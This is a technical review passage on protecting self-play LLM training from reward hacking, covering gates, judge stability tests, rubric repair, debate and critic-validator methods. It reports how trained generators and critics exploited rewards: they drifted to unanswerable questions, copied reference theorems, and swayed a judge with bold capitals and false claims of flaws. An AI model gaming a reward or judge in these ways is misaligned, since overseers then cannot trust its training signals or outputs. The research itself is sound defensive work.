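Pu and colleagues report that, surprisingly, the Python responder in the ungated self-agreement runs collapsed faster when the generator's reward used real outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. Their explanation is that a generator with accurate feedback writes clean, well-structured programs, and the responder's answers converge fastest on those.

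Both runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. On the twin task, the responder did better with the generator that had real outputs, at 0.38 against 0.18. Confirming the paradox would therefore take more runs. Still, it suggests that giving the generator more accurate feedback won't protect a responder whose own reward is wrong.

### How much a gate can leak

Pu and colleagues then let some of the failing programs through, with neither reward using real outputs. Letting 5% through widened the gap between self-agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

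A developer who watched only an average over several benchmarks would have missed a nearly total failure on the task in training. With a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that only with a 70% leak.

For fixed sets of tasks, theory predicts that learning still works as long as a checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones. A gate that admits every valid program and 40% of invalid ones easily meets that condition. Pu and colleagues think self-play is more fragile because the invalid programs also change what the generator writes next.

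Loosening the gate later didn't help either. With a 5% leak introduced after 150 strict steps, accuracy was 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. Oddly, the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start, though variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

A strict gate also doesn't supply new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the pool, and learning stalled. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new programs at the right difficulty, because leaks of up to 20% didn't increase the share that qualified.

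### What a gate for a learned judge would need

None of these rewards came from a learned judge. Running a program also settles the correct answer, which scoring an essay twice does not. A gate for judge-scored prompts would have to check whether the judge's ranking of the answers is stable when nothing relevant changes. It could include these tests:

- **Rescoring.** The judge scores the same answers again. This catches random variation in an LLM judge, but a deterministic reward model passes automatically.
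- **Paraphrase.** Another model rewords the prompt and changes the layout of the answers without changing their content. The ranking should stay the same.
- **Order.** A judge that compares two answers sees them in both orders.
- **Known answers.** The judge scores an answer that a gold judge has already approved. A low score suggests that the judge is too harsh on that prompt.

The earlier prompts A, where the answers really differ, and B, where the differences are mostly judge noise, show how well the paraphrase test might work. Suppose that changing the layout replaces half the noise variance with fresh noise. The correlation between the old and new scores is then

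(d² + s²/2) / (d² + s²),

which is 0.96 for A and 0.50 for B. If the gate required a measured correlation of at least 0.8 across six answers, over 90% of prompts like A would pass, along with nearly a fifth of prompts like B. So even a sensible gate could leak about as much as the 20% that Pu and colleagues' responder tolerated, and nobody knows whether their thresholds apply to learned judges.

If rewriting left the noise unchanged, both correlations would be 1 and the gate would stop nothing. For example, a judge that always prefers Python code would pass the gate if the paraphrases kept the code. Prompt-level bias would also pass. Only the known-answer test addresses that bias, and it needs a gold judge for every prompt or for a good sample of prompts.

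### Questions that only look hard

A second opinion can enter the generator's reward as well as the gate, as the quality score does in Language Self-Play. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, did both with a model that writes and answers questions about unlabeled images. For output in the right format, the generator's reward is

d + 0.2v + 0.2b, with d = min(c, 1 − c).

Here c is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one, so d peaks at 0.5 when half of them match. A supervisor, an LLM judge with the responder's current weights, sets v to 1 if the question is clear, answerable from the image and of its stated type, and to 0 otherwise. The bonus b runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for question types the generator has rarely written lately.

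Without these controls, the generator drifted toward questions that called for rough estimates of quantities nobody could read off the image. Answers to such questions tend to differ, which makes the questions look difficult. Late in training, fewer than 10% of the samples had both a valid question and a correct answer. Xu and colleagues had removed the controls but hadn't asked for bad questions, so the drift was unprompted. However, it exploited differences among answers rather than a learned judge's scores.

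They also varied how often training switched between the two roles. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks, and the starting model's average was 48.17.

| Version | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every 20 steps, no supervisor | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Switch every 20 steps, supervisor | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Switch every 5 steps, no supervisor | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
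| Switch every 5 steps, supervisor | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Switch every 5 steps, supervisor and bonus | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Fast switching helped at first and then led to a sharp drop without the supervisor. Quicker feedback apparently made it easier for the generator to find prompts that earned high reward, whether or not they were useful.

The reward alone is a weak defense because the generator can still earn more from an invalid question than from a valid one. An invalid question on which half the answers agree earns 0.5, while a valid one with 80% agreement earns 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4, before any bonus. RISE relies on a filter to keep invalid questions out of the responder's training. The filter also drops questions whose majority answer the supervisor rejects.

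Xu and colleagues checked the supervisor against a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The supervisor caught around 90% of the bad samples, and around 70% of the samples it rejected were bad. If half of 100 candidates were bad, it would reject 45 bad ones and about 19 good ones, leaving about 36, of which 5 would be bad. Its accuracy did not clearly decline during training, even though its weights were changing along with the responder's.

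The supervisor wouldn't stop prompt B, because a judge can score the answers to a perfectly valid request erratically.

### Rewarding a change in the response

G-Zero avoids judge scores altogether. Huang and colleagues have the generator write a question and a hint, then measure how much the hint changes the responder's probability for the answer it gave without help. For an unassisted answer a with T tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is

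δ = (1/T) × Σ [log π(aₜ | question, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | question, hint, a₁…aₜ₋₁)].

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or 0.69. A large shift is meant to require both a question that is hard for the responder and a hint that adds new information. DPO then trains the responder to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint to the one it wrote without it.

The generator's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200. The second is the share of the batch taken up by near-duplicates of the question, so if a fifth of the questions are alike, each of those loses 0.2. The average δ in the filtered training data was only 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the type of request, so either penalty can easily outweigh it.

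The generator can't earn reward from judge noise on prompt B here, because no judge scores the answers. But a hint can change an answer without improving it. Telling the responder to write its advice as a letter from a sea captain would alter nearly every sentence and could earn a high δ. DPO would then treat the captain's letter as the better answer, so the errors would be in the training labels instead of the generator's reward.

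Huang and colleagues report a similar concern about hints that give away the solution. They therefore train on only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, even though the generator is rewarded for a high δ. The cutoff is each round's median, so half the pairs would still pass if all the hints became more intrusive. The median did rise between the first and second rounds. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the generator finding more informative hints for a stronger responder, but δ alone doesn't show whether hints are informative or intrusive.

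The improvements are modest. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for a Qwen model and from 42.77% to 43.90% for a Llama model. In the filter comparison, one round gave 34.96% with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65% with all the pairs, and 34.04% with the upper half. But the upper half had the best result on AlpacaEval, 9.68% against 9.07%, so the filter's benefit depends on the task.

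Averaging over tokens stops the generator from getting a higher reward just by eliciting long answers. It may favor short answers instead, because δ and answer length had a rank correlation of −0.41.

### Rewarding tasks that move the responder the right way

Two tasks can have the same success rate and teach very different things. *CompassPlay* tries to pay the generator for what a task would teach. It computes the gradient g of the responder's loss on a verified solution to the task, and the gradient g_ref of its loss on reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

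η × (g · g_ref).

The dot product also grows with the size of g, so the reward instead uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients g and g_ref. With g_ref = (1, 0), a task with g = (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A task with g = (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1, so it ranks higher by cosine. In one comparison, the cosine version scored higher than the dot-product version late in training, by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

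For coding, the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. Over three random seeds, average coding accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for a reward based on difficulty. On mathematics, accuracy was 50.4% compared with 47.7%, but the results varied so much between seeds that this gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. A single run that didn't train the generator reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward may have added nothing there.

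In the experiments on formal proofs, the generator saw a theorem that the responder had already proved, and that proof was also the reference. The easiest way to match the reference gradient was to copy the theorem, and by iteration 75 about 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies. Under the difficulty reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies by iteration 40. Nobody had asked for copies, so this is clear evidence that a trained generator can find an unintended way to earn its reward.

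Multiplying the cosine by 1 − J fixed most of this. J is the share of distinct tokens that the two statements have in common, so a near-copy with J = 0.9 keeps only a tenth of its reward. The copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 on, and the responder matched the difficulty baseline's final total of solved theorems with 40% fewer GPU-hours. The final totals were close, at 2,031 of 3,323 theorems for the responder and 2,010 for the baseline, and each method was run once.

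Both domains had a program to verify solutions. With a learned judge, prompt B would probably earn less from this reward than from a spread score, because random errors in choosing the best answer wouldn't systematically point toward the reference. Consistent errors might, for example if the reference answers all used bullet points and the judge preferred bullet points, in which case the gradients could align because of the layout. Noise could also make a hopeless task eligible, since the method only considers tasks that the responder solves in some attempts but not all.

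### Retraining the judge on generated prompts

Changing the generator's reward doesn't fix the judge's errors, and the responder may still train on them. Ye and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model while eva runs, which would target judge noise directly. Retraining would have to remove about a quarter of prompt B's noise variance for prompt A to overtake B in expected spread score.

The labels limit what retraining can achieve. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't correct prompt-level bias, and new labels from people or a gold judge cost money. J-Zero's labels are free, but they may have become less reliable as training went on.

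Retraining also lags behind the generator, which can move to new weak spots as soon as the old ones stop earning reward. Labeling a few answers to the generator's latest prompts in every round would shorten the delay. The old comparisons also need to stay in the training data, or the judge may get worse at scoring ordinary prompts.

### Repairing rubrics with confirmed exploits

When the judge works from a checklist, developers can repair the checklist without retraining anything. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, do this for medical tasks. A language model writes each task together with a rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Before the responder trains on the task, the following happens:

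1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that scores well while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. If the honest answer doesn't lead by at least 0.20, a repair step proposes new criteria.
4. A positive criterion survives only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't. A negative criterion has to catch the exploit and spare the honest answer.
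5. A fresh attack tests the rewritten task, and the system adopts the rewrite only if the exploit's lead has shrunk.

The task enters training after at most two rounds of repair, even if the adversary still wins, so this isn't a gate. Another language model reads the confirmed exploits and rewrites the instructions for generating future tasks and rubrics, but training changes only the responder's weights.

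Almost 99% of the original rubrics failed the 0.20 test. In the rewrites the system adopted, the average lead of a new exploit over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Because these results come from a deliberate attack, they show that the rubrics were easy to exploit, but not how often a responder would exploit them unprompted.

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 pairs of answers from ordinary training in which the answer with the higher rubric score lost a comparison that ignored the rubric. In a third of the pairs, the higher-scoring answer contained false or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized. Another 29% resulted from loose wording in the rubric, such as "mentions in some way", and in 14% the rubric's answer was wrong, outdated or only one of several defensible choices.

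On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter responder scored 0.424 with unrepaired rubrics. Letting the tasks and rubrics adapt without the adversary produced most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. The full method also gained 10.3 points over unrepaired rubrics when a frozen copy of the starting model filled every role except the responder's, so the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger teacher.

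Repair can't fix an error that the honest answer and the exploit share, because no useful criterion would separate them. Repair also relies on the judge to decide whether each answer meets a new criterion. The adversary often found new loopholes, beating the first repair in 247 of 293 cases.

### Giving the judge a critic

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM judge supplies the reward, and it may accept a convincing wrong answer because nobody has pointed out the mistake. Google DeepMind's paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds an opponent that looks for mistakes. One model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, and the first may reply. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution was correct. After training, developers keep only the first model's opening answer.

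In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton summarize the results on competition mathematics. Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy leveled off at a higher peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on an answer key. If those two methods peaked at 60% and 80%, for instance, debate would peak at 69%.

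The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It used capital letters and bold type, and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that had no limit on the length of visible criticism. The researchers limited each visible turn to 150 words, which may also have removed some useful criticism.

All of this work used existing problems. If a trained prompt generator were rewarded when the responder's average score is low, a critic that can persuade the judge to reject correct answers would give the generator a new way to earn reward. The generator could look for prompts on which empty criticism works best.

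Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, reduce this risk by having an outside validator settle the argument. Their critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a false date or a failing test case, and the validator checks it. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the responder earns 0. Otherwise the responder earns 1. The formal objective is

max over responders, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)],

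where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s passes check c. A good enough critic always finds the worst flaw, so one check can stand in for all of them.

In eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 88.9% of the claims were correct after this training. Checking every claim during training gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. Training against ArmoRM, the reward model that eva used, gave 72.3%. On four-sentence biographies, ArmoRM training lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.4%.

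The critic has to be skilled for this to work. After training, about 11% of the claims in the longer biographies were still false, so a critic that picked claims at random would usually pick a true one. The method also works only for claims the validator can check, in this case against Wikipedia. A prompt generator with a low-average reward might drift toward people whom Wikipedia covers badly, since even true claims about them would fail the check.

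### Cost and coverage

None of the studies fully tests the methods where they would be most useful, with a trained prompt generator and difficulty measured from a learned judge's scores of answer quality. The studies of execution gates, RISE, G-Zero and gradient alignment trained the generator but did not measure difficulty this way. The debate and outside-validator studies kept the prompts fixed and trained only the models that answer or criticize. J-Zero and rubric repair come closer because both use a learned judge and a generator that changes, although rubric repair changes only the generator's instructions.

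| Method | Extra cost | Errors it removes | Exploit it leaves | Prompt generator when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution gate | Two runs of each program | Tasks without a stable answer | Stable tasks that teach little | Trained |
| Stability gate for a learned judge | Rewriting and rescoring the answers | Noise that changes with wording or layout | Errors that survive rewriting | Proposal only |
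| Validity supervisor | Extra judge calls for each question | Unclear or unanswerable questions | Clear prompts that the judge scores badly | Trained |
| Response-shift reward | A second answer and a probability calculation | Judge error in the generator's reward | Hints that change an answer without improving it | Trained |
| Gradient alignment | About a third more GPU time in the coding runs | Hard tasks unrelated to the target skills | Copies of the reference, unless penalized | Trained |
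| Judge retraining | New labels in every round | Noise that the labels can correct | Prompt-level bias and wrong labels | Trained in J-Zero |
| Rubric repair | Extra answers and up to two rewrites per task | Many loose or missing criteria | Errors that the honest answer shares | New instructions, fixed weights |
| Debate | A second model and a longer exchange | Some convincing wrong answers | Empty but persuasive criticism | None |
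| Critic with outside validator | A critic and a check on each criticism | False claims that a tool can test | Claims outside the validator's reach | None |
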